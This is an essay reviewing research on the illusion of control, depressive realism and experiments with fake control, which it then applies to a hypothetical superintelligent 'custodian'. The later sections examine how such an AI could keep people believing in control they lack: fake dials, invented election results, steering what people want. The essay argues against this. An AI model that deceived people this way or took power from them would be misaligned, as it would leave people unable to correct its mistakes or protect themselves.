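Ellen Langer, who ran the Arden House experiment with Rodin, described the illusion of control in 1975. Clark and Wohl (2021), in *Langer’s Illusion of Control and the Cognitive Model of Disordered Gambling*, recount her best-known test. She sold office workers $1 lottery tickets in the form of football player cards. She let 27 people pick their own card and gave each of the other 26 a card that matched one a chooser had picked. Just before the draw, she asked them what price they would sell their tickets for. Those who had chosen wanted $8.67 on average, and the others wanted $1.96.

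In another experiment, some people learned the three numbers on their ticket over several days and others learned them all at once. Langer then offered to swap the ticket for one in a lottery with obviously better odds. Of those who had learned their numbers gradually, 64% kept the worse ticket, compared with 32% of the others.

Langer thought people treat a game of chance like a game of skill when the two share features such as choice, familiar materials, active involvement or an opponent. But a high asking price doesn't prove that people expect to win. Klusowski, Small and Simmons (2021) point out that someone may like the player on the card they picked, or dread giving up a ticket they chose and then seeing it win. The second experiment is harder to explain this way, because the people who learned their numbers gradually also said they were more confident of winning.

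### Does choosing create the illusion?

Other researchers struggled to repeat these results. A team in Quebec had little success with coin tosses and dice. *The illusion of the illusion of control* (2015), a post on a statistics blog, quotes a 1995 article by Kühberger and others, who ran four experiments and reported that "None of them was successful". They suspected that many other failures had never been published.

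Some studies did find an illusion of control. In *The deployment of personal luck* (2002), people who had a choice in a game of chance felt luckier and thought they were more likely to win. A meta-analysis, *Recent developments in the experimental investigation of the illusion of control*, found an average effect size of 0.62, which is fairly large. It covered several ways of producing the illusion, not just choice. This average will be too high if researchers did not publish studies that found no effect.

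Klusowski and colleagues expected the effect of choice to be robust, and tested it in 17 preregistered experiments with 10,825 people. In the first nine, people either chose or were given dice numbers, colours on a roulette wheel or identical-looking chocolates. Choosing made no reliable difference to how confident they were, how much they bet or how much they expected to enjoy the chocolate. The bets were sensitive to real control, though. When some numbers were more likely to win, people who could choose bet an average of 25 cents out of 50, compared with 20 cents for those who couldn't. When all the numbers had the same chance, both groups bet an average of 18 cents.

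In four later experiments, people estimated the chance that their box contained a prize, and those who had chosen their box gave slightly higher estimates. In one experiment with three boxes, their estimates averaged 35.6%, compared with 32.1% for people who hadn't chosen. But a gap like this can appear even if choosing a box doesn't change anyone's estimate. Suppose 80 people in 100 think the three boxes are equally likely to win, and the other 20 each have a favourite that they give a 50% chance, and give the other two 25% each.

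1. If everyone chooses, the 20 take their favourites. The average estimate for one's own box is 0.8 × 33.3 + 0.2 × 50 = 36.7%.
2. If the experimenter hands out boxes at random, the 20 get their favourites only a third of the time, and the average is 33.3%.

The choosers seem more deluded, although both groups believed the same things all along. To check whether this explained their results, Klusowski and colleagues asked some people to estimate the odds before anyone had a box. Choosing did not make people give their favourite box higher odds.

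Monson, James and colleagues (2024), in *Illusion of Control or Passive Superstition?*, repeated the last of these experiments with 3,064 people and told them that the three boxes had equal chances. Even so, 20.7% gave unequal odds before anyone had a box, 22.2% after receiving one at random and 22.0% after choosing one. About a fifth of people believed the odds were unequal in each case, so choosing alone seems to have little or no effect. The belief was more common among people with more severe gambling problems and those who believed in things like fate and horoscopes.

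Clark and Wohl defend part of Langer's idea. In real lotteries, people often pick birthdays because they already think those numbers are special, and choosing may be one of many things that strengthen a belief that more than chance is involved. The box experiments also had no opponent, and participants could do nothing except choose, so the results are weak evidence about the other features on Langer's list.

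### The button and the light

Lauren Alloy and Lyn Abramson, who co-wrote the 1978 helplessness theory, tested a different kind of illusion in 1979. They recruited 288 students, half of whom were depressed according to a questionnaire. On each trial, a student chose whether to press a button, and then a green light either came on or didn't. Afterwards the students rated how much control they had over the light. Helplessness theory suggested that the depressed students would underestimate their control.

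| Experiment | Real control | Ratings by students who weren't depressed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Some, in three different amounts | About right |
| 2 | None, with the light rare or frequent | Too high when the light was frequent |
| 3 | None, in a game that won or lost them money | Too high when they won |
| 4 | Some, in a game that won or lost them money | Too low when they lost |

The depressed students judged their control fairly accurately in all four experiments. Alloy and Abramson called them "sadder but wiser", and the claim that depressed people judge their control more accurately became known as depressive realism. One possible explanation is that healthy people protect their mood by taking credit for good outcomes and denying responsibility for bad ones, and that depressed people have lost this protection.

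### Why a frequent light feels controlled

The second experiment has a simpler explanation. The frequent light came on in 75% of trials whether or not students pressed, so ΔP was zero. But what students saw depended on how often they pressed. The table shows what three students would typically see over 40 trials.

| Trials with a press | Press, light | Press, no light | No press, light | No press, no light |
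|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | 27 | 9 | 3 | 1 |
| 20 | 15 | 5 | 15 | 5 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 27 | 9 |

The first student sees the light come on after 27 presses, and has only four trials without a press in which to learn that it comes on anyway. If the light came on in only 25% of trials, the student would see it follow a press nine times.

Matute, Blanco and colleagues (2015), in *Illusions of causality*, review experiments in which people reported more influence when either the outcome or its supposed cause occurred more often. They see the same pattern outside the laboratory. Many Americans use alternative medicine for back pain, which often goes away by itself, but few use it for conditions that rarely clear up untreated.

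This could explain depressive realism without assuming that people overestimate their control in order to feel good. Depressed people tend to be less active, so they press less, see fewer coincidences and get less misleading evidence. Blanco, Matute and Vadillo (2012), in *Mediating Role of Activity Level in the Depressive Realism Effect*, tested this on 49 students who tried to make a flash reappear by pressing the space bar. The flashes followed a preset order and came quickly on 38 of 50 trials. On average, the students rated their control at 37 out of 100. Those with more depressive symptoms pressed less and tended to give lower ratings, but among students who pressed equally often, symptoms made almost no difference to the ratings.

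Blanco and colleagues then used instructions to change how often people pressed. One group of 95 pressed on 48% of trials on average, and another group of 103 pressed on 65%. Depressive symptoms no longer predicted people's ratings, as expected if the explanation is right. The two groups' average ratings were 26 and 31, a difference that could be due to chance, so the better evidence that pressing itself strengthens the illusion comes from the other experiments in Matute and colleagues' review.

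### The gaps between trials

The students who weren't depressed may not have been wrong. Msetfi, Murphy and colleagues (2005) varied the time between trials in *Depressive Realism and Outcome Density Bias in Contingency Judgments*. Depressive realism appeared only when the gaps were long and the light came on often, according to *Accounting for individual differences in human associative learning*.

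During a gap between trials, nobody presses and no light comes on. Suppose a student presses on 20 of 40 trials and sees the light 15 times with a press and 15 times without. If she also counts 40 gaps as times when she didn't press and saw no light, the chance of light without a press falls from 15/20 to 15/60, or 0.25. ΔP, the chance of light with a press minus the chance without, is then 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5, and a rating of 50 out of 100 would be correct. On this view, the depressed students gave the "right" answer because they ignored the gaps.

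Whether the gaps should count is debatable, since the students couldn't press the button during them. But people don't usually experience life as a series of separate trials, and someone judging whether a pill works would naturally think about the days when they took nothing and felt no better.

Long gaps between trials may also explain why depressive realism appeared in *Using Mobile Phones to Examine and Enhance Perceptions of Control*, in which 106 students tried to control a sound on their phones during an ordinary day, with trials about 12 minutes apart on average. Students with few symptoms overestimated their control, and those with more symptoms judged it more accurately. But the more depressed group included anyone who scored above 5 on a 63-point scale, so many of them were hardly depressed.

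### Does depressive realism hold up?

In 2012, Michael Moore and David Fresco combined 75 studies of depressive realism, which included 7,305 people and covered several kinds of judgement, not just control. Depressed people were more realistic by only 0.07 standard deviations, so a randomly chosen depressed person would be less optimistically biased than a randomly chosen person without depression about 52% of the time.

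Depressed and non-depressed people were both too positive on average, by 0.14 and 0.29 standard deviations respectively. The difference between the groups was larger in studies that had no objective standard of accuracy (0.15) than in those that had one (0.03). Depressive realism was also more likely to appear when researchers measured depression with questionnaires instead of interviews.

People with more serious problems don't seem to be more realistic about their control. Cobbs tested clinically depressed people and found them no more accurate about it than others. In *Action-Outcome Knowledge Dissociates From Behavior in Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder Following Contingency Degradation*, patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder had more depressive symptoms than the comparison group, but both groups felt more in control when rewards were frequent.

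The most direct recent test is *Sadder ≠ Wiser* (Dev, Moore and colleagues, 2022), a preregistered version of the button task with 246 online workers and 134 students. (Don Moore is not the Moore cited earlier.) According to Neuroscience News' *New Study Undermines the Theory That Depressed People Are Just More Realistic*, some people had no control over a light that came on a quarter of the time, some had no control over one that came on three quarters of the time, and some had partial control.

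Depressed people were not more realistic in either sample. Among the online workers, those with more symptoms overestimated their control, though the researchers thought anxiety might be responsible. Among the students, symptoms made little difference. Depression also didn't reduce people's overconfidence about their scores on an intelligence test.

Alloy rejected the result in an interview that Jordan News reprinted in *Sadder but wiser?*. She said Dev and colleagues had repeated only the second of the four original experiments, the one with the least robust findings, and had measured depression on a day before the task. She added that they kept asking people during the task how likely the light was to follow a press, while the original researchers had waited until the end. She also considered it unusual that the people who weren't depressed showed no illusion of control.

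That last objection is the most serious, because depression can't reduce an illusion that nobody has. Perhaps the repeated questions made everyone think harder about the button. But if a few questions can remove the illusion, healthy people probably don't depend on it to protect their mood. Alloy herself said that depressed people are more accurate only under certain conditions, and that the popular version of the idea is too broad.

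Newer research on everyday events doesn't support the popular version either. *Depression is linked to a genuine pessimistic bias* (Dolan, 2026) reports a study of 372 adults with either many depressive symptoms or very few. They estimated how likely 40 ordinary events were to happen to them in the next month, and later reported which ones had happened. The least depressed expected too many good events and the most depressed expected too few, so both groups were biased. The study measured optimism rather than control, and people can expect good things without thinking they will cause them.

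### Do most people overestimate their control?

Cobbs found that people overestimated their control when it was low and underestimated it when it was high. We would expect this pattern if people were unsure and guessed somewhere in the middle. When the true answer is 0 on a scale from 0 to 100, every mistake is an overestimate, so an average above 0 doesn't show that people are biased in their own favour.

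People with no control over an outcome overestimate their control more when the outcome is frequent, so guessing can't fully explain the illusion. The illusion should therefore be strongest in people who act often, usually get what they want and seldom see what happens when they do nothing. Those conditions are common under a kind custodian, even one that doesn't deceive anyone.

### Does overestimating control make people happier?

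In 1988, Shelley Taylor and Jonathon Brown made the best-known case that people overestimate their control and are happier for it. They argued that most people view themselves too favourably, exaggerate their control and are too optimistic about their future, and that depressed people have fewer of these "positive illusions". The illusions also seemed to go with being happy, caring about others and working productively, so Taylor and Brown concluded that they support mental health.

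Randall Colvin and Jack Block objected in 1994 that many of the studies could not show who was wrong. If most people say they are kinder than average, some must be mistaken, but others really are. They also thought that experiments on mildly depressed students pressing buttons in a laboratory were a poor basis for conclusions about mental health. Taylor and Brown replied that they were defending mild illusions that people adjust in response to evidence, not gross delusions.

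Later studies reached conflicting results. In 1995 Colvin, Block and David Funder compared people's views of themselves with how friends and trained observers saw them, and found that those who rated themselves too highly had poorer social skills and were less well adjusted. In 2003 Taylor and others reported that people with flattering views of themselves were well adjusted and well liked. Both studies were about people's opinions of their own qualities, so they are weak evidence about control.

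The weakness of depressive realism removes one of Taylor and Brown's main reasons for thinking that illusions of control are healthy. Even a strong link between mood and the illusion wouldn't show that the illusion improves mood. If Blanco and colleagues are right, low mood makes people less active, and being less active makes them judge their control more accurately. Convincing a depressed student that the button worked might then not improve her mood.

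People who believe they have more control don't always have better mental health. In three online experiments, Msetfi and colleagues found that people who reported high control had more of the euphoric symptoms of bipolar disorder. These people might have scored well on a simple measure of cheerfulness.

The illusion of control can cost gamblers money. Some slot machines have a button for stopping the reels, although the result is already set by the time anyone can press it. Others let people bet on more lines at once, which brings small wins more often without improving the overall return. Clark and Wohl report a robust link between illusory beliefs about control and gambling problems. They also describe an experiment in which people with gambling problems were more likely than others to overestimate how well a fictional medicine worked. Causation could run in both directions, since people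 who gamble a lot see many coincidences between what they do and what they win.

A better argument for overestimating control is that underestimating it can be harder to correct. A tenant who wrongly thinks her landlord will ignore her never calls, so she never learns that he would have fixed the boiler. A tenant who wrongly thinks he will listen finds out after a few wasted calls. Slight overconfidence may therefore serve people well when they have some control to discover, and when they have none, they lose only the effort. But if the boiler often restarts by itself soon after a call, even the overconfident tenant may never learn that calling has no effect.

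## Could a false belief in control replace the real thing?

A custodian could keep people from learning that their actions had no effect. If a belief in control makes people feel better whether or not it is true, the custodian could give them that belief without giving up any power. Psychologists have tested part of this idea by lying to people about how much control they had.

### Experiments in which the control was a fiction

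Geer, Davison and Gatchel (1970) asked 40 people to react as quickly as they could to the start of each 6-second electric shock. After ten trials, they told half the people that faster reactions would shorten the shocks, and the other half only that the shocks would be shorter. Everyone then got 3-second shocks, however quickly they reacted.

The people who believed they had control sweated less when each shock began, and had fewer bursts of sweating at other times. This is a good test because both groups expected shorter shocks and got them. But sweating measures arousal, and being calmer doesn't necessarily mean being happier.

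Sanderson, Rapee and Barlow (1989) studied 20 people with panic disorder, who have sudden attacks of intense fear. All 20 breathed air containing 5.5% carbon dioxide for 15 minutes, which can bring on panic in such patients. Each patient had a dial on the chair, and the experimenters said it would lower the carbon dioxide whenever a light was on. The light stayed on throughout for ten patients and never came on for the other ten. The dial had no effect in either group.

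The patients who saw the light had fewer and milder panic symptoms. They were also less anxious, had fewer catastrophic thoughts and were less likely to report a panic attack.

Telch, Silverman and Schmidt (1996), in *Effects of Anxiety Sensitivity and Perceived Control on Emotional Responding*, gave 72 students about as much caffeine as four cups of coffee contain. They left half the students with a supposed antidote and asked them to take it only if they felt too uncomfortable. They told the other half that the effects would probably last several hours. Nobody took the antidote. The table shows average scores for panic symptoms before the caffeine and 75 minutes after it.

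| | Had the "antidote" | Told the effects would last |
|---|---|---|
| Students who fear signs of arousal, such as a racing heart | 4.2, then 3.6 | 5.6, then 9.1 |
| Students who don't | 0.6, then 1.6 | 0.5, then 1.7 |

The antidote seems to have helped only the students who were afraid of the caffeine's effects. That is plausible, since the others had little fear to relieve, but the difference between fearful students and the rest was not quite statistically significant.

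These results don't show whether believing in control comforts people or learning that they have none upsets them. Half of Sanderson's patients spent 15 minutes waiting for a light that never came on, and half of Telch's students were told they had no control over the caffeine's effects. Neither experiment had a group that was told nothing about control. If learning that they had no control caused the distress, a custodian could prevent it by not mentioning control, without deceiving anyone.

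Experiments on control over oneself have the same problem. *Disorder Relevant or Disorder Specific* (2025) describes one in which Gagné and Radomsky staged a fake brain recording. They told some people that it showed a high risk of losing control over their thoughts and behaviour, and others that their risk was low. The "high risk" group then checked their work more often in a typing task. An authority can evidently change people's behaviour by lying to them about control, but the lie may work only by frightening them.

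*Instructional Set and Physiological Response to CO2 Inhalation* (1999) did include a neutral group. Thirty-seven patients with panic disorder each watched one of three videos before breathing 5% and later 7% carbon dioxide. One video explained how to use a dial that really lowered the concentration, another assured patients that the procedure was safe, and the third gave only basic instructions. Assessors judged who panicked without knowing which video each patient had seen.

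The three groups did not differ reliably in how often they panicked. Reassurance made breathing feel easier at 5% carbon dioxide but not at 7%. Unlike Sanderson's study, this one used a working dial, and it had only about a 53% chance of detecting an effect of the size its researchers expected. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that believing in control reliably prevents panic. In a study of 229 adults in Vermont, people's general sense of control over anxiety also did not predict how badly they reacted to carbon dioxide, although their fear of bodily sensations did.

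### People whose keys did nothing

Most of these fictions were easy to believe, but Meier and colleagues made theirs less believable for the 80 volunteers whose keys could not stop the noise and shocks. To discourage these volunteers from thinking that their key presses worked, the experimenters timed the signal to press so that the noise and shocks usually continued for a while afterwards. Each volunteer went through 45 bouts and rated their control from 1 to 7 after every nine.

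People with real control rated their control at 3.4 on average, compared with about 2.4 for people with none. The researchers then used a statistical model to sort all 130 people who received noise and shocks by how their ratings changed during the session.

| Perceived control | People | Had real control | Had none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low throughout | 50 | 8 | 42 |
| Rising | 28 | 21 | 7 |
| Medium throughout | 52 | 21 | 31 |

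The low group felt more helpless than the other two, even after Meier and colleagues allowed for who had real control. Its depression scores rose more than the medium group's and may have risen more than the rising group's. Real control by itself made no reliable difference to those scores. The medium and rising groups did equally well, although 31 of the 52 people in the medium group had no control and most people in the rising group had real control. Meier and colleagues suggest that a slightly exaggerated sense of control might make people more resilient.

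These results are only correlational, because the volunteers' own ratings determined their group. Someone who arrived in low spirits might feel less in control and react worse to the noise, without either causing the other. The volunteers also rated their control and their helplessness at the same moments, and the two questions are nearly opposites.

Some of the low ratings were accurate, because the people who gave them had working keys but never found out how to use them. The eight people in the low group whose keys worked pressed the right one on only 26% of trials, when guessing would have been right about 33% of the time.

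An experimenter could settle the question by randomly giving some people a stronger belief in their control. Meier and colleagues tried to do this with the 80 people whose keys did nothing, telling 40 of them that they coped with difficulties better than 91% of people. The flattering feedback didn't raise their confidence, improve their mood or change how much control they reported during the task, so the study can't show what a stronger belief would have done.

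The 38 people who had no noise or shocks felt most in control. Their average rating was 5.8, although they pressed the right key no more often than chance. They had only been told to press a key quickly, so they may have been rating how easily they could do that. But perhaps people also seldom feel out of control when nothing is hurting them. If so, a kind custodian might not need to do much to make people feel in control.

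### The argument that an illusion would be enough

Someone who wanted to defend false control could argue as follows:

1. When people go through the same events, those who believe they have control feel better, even if they are wrong.
2. Control improves people's wellbeing only by making them believe they have it.
3. A custodian could keep people believing in control they don't have.
4. So a custodian could give people everything that control does for their wellbeing while keeping all the power.

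Some evidence supports the first step. Besides the experiments with shocks and carbon dioxide, people performed better after noise if they had a button but never pressed it, and a drug gave male rats the benefits of control when they had none. Miller's minimax hypothesis, in *Controllability and Human Stress*, also implies that a false belief in control should comfort people as much as a true one while it lasts, because the comfort comes from thinking their own response will limit the danger.

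But the experiments were short. Sanderson's patients believed in their dial for 15 minutes, and Telch's students in their antidote for little more than an hour, and all of them faced something unpleasant that would soon end. A woman who believes for thirty years that an alarm button by her bed would bring help might be calmer every night, or she might stop thinking about the button within a month. The evidence that people who overestimate their control are happier in everyday life is too weak to show which is more likely.

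A false belief in control can also weaken when people see evidence against it. Geer and colleagues' volunteers saw the shocks get shorter just after being told that quick reactions would shorten them, and Telch's students never tried the antidote, so neither group had much reason to doubt what they'd been told. Meier and colleagues' volunteers without control had 45 chances to notice that their keys did nothing, and about half of them rated their control as low throughout. So people can go on believing they have control if things turn out well or if they don't test it, but many stop believing when their actions repeatedly have no effect.

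People under a kind custodian would often get what they wanted, which would help a false belief in control to last. The belief would be most likely to collapse when something went badly wrong, because people would then try to use the control they thought they had.

### What happens if people find out

If the fiction had a 1% chance of being exposed each year, it would have about a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of lasting a century. A superintelligence might do far better, but it would have to deceive everyone every year, since one person who learned the truth could tell the rest.

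None of these experiments shows how people would react to learning that their control was false. Telch and colleagues explained the deception only after students had filled in the last questionnaire, and students who had believed in a fake pill for an hour would have little reason to be upset. The nearest evidence is from studies of losing real choices, which slowed learning in Perlmuter and Monty's students and severely distressed Stroebel's monkeys.

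Discovering the deception would also make people distrust any real control they were offered later. If the people of a town learned that the custodian had been inventing their election results for forty years, they would have no reason to believe the next result, even if it was genuine. Giving them real control might then not make them feel in control.

### What real control does besides comfort people

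The second step of the argument, that control helps only through belief, is the weakest. Experimenters who study false control give everyone the same shocks or the same air so that they can isolate the effect of the belief. But outside the laboratory, people want control mainly to get better results. Sanderson's patients with the light felt better than the others, but they would presumably have felt better still if the dial had worked.

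Suppose a custodian sets the temperature in 1,000 flats, each with its own dial, and makes 20 of them too cold for their tenants. If the dials work, those 20 tenants can turn up the heat. With fake dials, all 1,000 tenants may feel in control, but the 20 stay cold. They may not complain, because they think they set the temperature themselves, so false control can also hide the custodian's mistakes.

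Even if the custodian were too intelligent to make many mistakes about heating, it could still be wrong about what people care about, which they might know better. And if its aims were bad, real control would be people's only protection. A fake vote would comfort them equally well whether the custodian was doing what was best for them or slowly running down the food supply.

People also learn by acting and seeing what happens. A town council that makes real decisions about its water will sometimes get them wrong, and its members will learn from the mistakes. If the custodian quietly ignores the council and supplies perfect water, the members may become confident without learning how to manage the supply, and they would be in serious trouble if the custodian ever stopped.

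### Could a superintelligence keep up a perfect illusion?

A defender of false control can reply that a superintelligence would deceive people more skilfully than a psychologist who gives them a dial that does nothing. It would know what each person wanted, foresee when they might become suspicious, and make every action seem to work.

For anything people can easily test, though, the simplest way to make an action seem to work is to let it work. Suppose the tenant turns up her dial on some evenings but not others, and the custodian makes the room warm only when she does. ΔP is then 1, and she has objective control over tonight's heating, even though the custodian could take it away tomorrow. She is mistaken only if she thinks nobody could overrule her.

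The custodian could avoid giving her control by deceiving her senses, for example by making her feel warm in a cold room. That would be a much larger deception than telling her a dial works, and she would need protection from all the effects of the cold she could no longer feel.

A false belief in control is easiest to keep up when people can't test it for themselves. A voter can't vote both ways and compare the results, and one vote hardly ever decides an election. If the custodian ignored the votes and announced a believable result, each voter would see what she would have seen in a real election. The same is true of a petition about energy policy or a veto that nobody has tried to use. So a custodian would probably find it easiest to fake control over the rules, which is also the control people would most need if they disagreed with the custodian.

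### Feeling in charge without being in charge

A custodian that could influence what people wanted might not need to lie to them about particular dials or votes. Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023), in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, argue that people could lose real power over their future while still feeling in charge. Their concern is AI systems that try to do what people intend. If such a system can also change people's intentions, the easiest way to satisfy people may be to make them want what it can readily provide.

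Psychologists use the term "sense of agency" for the feeling that one is causing one's own actions and their effects. According to a leading theory that Mitelut and colleagues describe, it works like this:

1. When a person acts, the brain predicts what should happen next.
2. It compares the prediction with what the senses report.
3. If the two match, the person feels that she caused the result.

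This comparison usually takes about a second. It helps a woman tell whether she moved her arm or somebody else did, but not why she wanted to move it. If an AI has spent a year steering her towards a career and she then applies for a job in it, the application will feel like her own act.

But a sense of agency is different from perceived control. The woman can feel that she is filling in the form herself and still believe, correctly, that the custodian decides who gets the job. So a custodian could leave everyone's sense of agency intact without convincing them that they controlled anything important. It would have to rely on people not thinking about whether they did. Mitelut and colleagues cite experiments in which people preferred actions with immediate effects, and chose actions they had more control over instead of better ones. People like that might happily spend their time on games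 and gardens, where they can see results at once.

Mitelut and colleagues support their argument with simulations in which simple artificial agents learn from an AI's recommendations. Even when the AI was truthful and didn't force the agents to do anything, small accidental biases in its advice could grow and narrow their choices. When the AI could also affect what the agents valued, it changed their goals drastically, even if its influence was ten to a hundred times weaker than other influences. The simulations show that this process is possible, but not that it happens to people, and simulated agents have no feelings of control. Sharma and colleagues' study of Claude's users provides a little evidence about people. Users gave above-average ratings to conversations in which they seemed to have adopted false beliefs.

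People may also be content with very little influence. Perlmuter and Monty describe students who had to learn 12 pairs of words. The table gives the average number they remembered over four tests.

| What students chose | Pairs remembered |
|---|---|
| A word for all 12 pairs | 7.1 |
| A word for the first three pairs only | 6.7 |
| A word for the last three pairs only | 5.2 |
| Nothing | 5.4 |

Making a few choices at the beginning helped nearly as much as choosing everything. In another experiment, researchers told students that their list was already fixed, then asked which words they would have chosen. The students had to learn other words, but they still learned more than students who weren't asked. Perlmuter and Monty compare this with the comment cards in hotel rooms, which make guests feel that "somebody cares what I think".

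If those results hold up, a custodian could give people some of the benefit of control without lying to them, by asking their opinions about decisions it had already made. This might work better than a lie, because the students who knew their choices were hypothetical did well, while those who had made what seemed like real choices and then lost them did badly. But these experiments measured how well students learned lists of words. People might find it much more insulting to be asked where they want to live when their answer couldn't matter.

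### What a perfect illusion would leave out

Suppose the custodian made no mistakes, wanted the best for people and could never be found out. People would feel in control all their lives, and things would go as well as if they were. But they would have no influence over anything the custodian only pretended to let them control, and many of their beliefs about their own lives would be false. A woman who had campaigned for years to save a forest might die proud of having saved it, even though the custodian had decided before she was born to keep it.

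Whether she has lost anything depends on what makes a life go well, and philosophers disagree about that. According to hedonism, only pleasant and unpleasant feelings count, so she has lost nothing. If a life goes well when a person gets what she wants, she has lost something, because she wanted to save the forest, not just to feel that she had. Others think that achievement, knowledge or running one's own life is good for a person whether or not she wants or enjoys it, so on their view, too, she is worse off than she thinks.

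In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experiences they liked. He argued that most would refuse to plug in because they want to do things, not just feel as if they were doing them. In 2010 Felipe De Brigard asked students to imagine that they were already in such a machine, and many said they would stay. People may refuse to plug in partly because they are attached to the life they know. If so, people who had grown up with false control might choose to keep it even after learning the truth.

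Mitelut and colleagues argue that people need agency to live well, but they allow that an AI might do more for people's wellbeing by choosing their goals than by serving the goals they chose themselves. Psychologists can't settle this by measuring mood, because the woman who only thinks she saved the forest would give the same answers as the woman who did.
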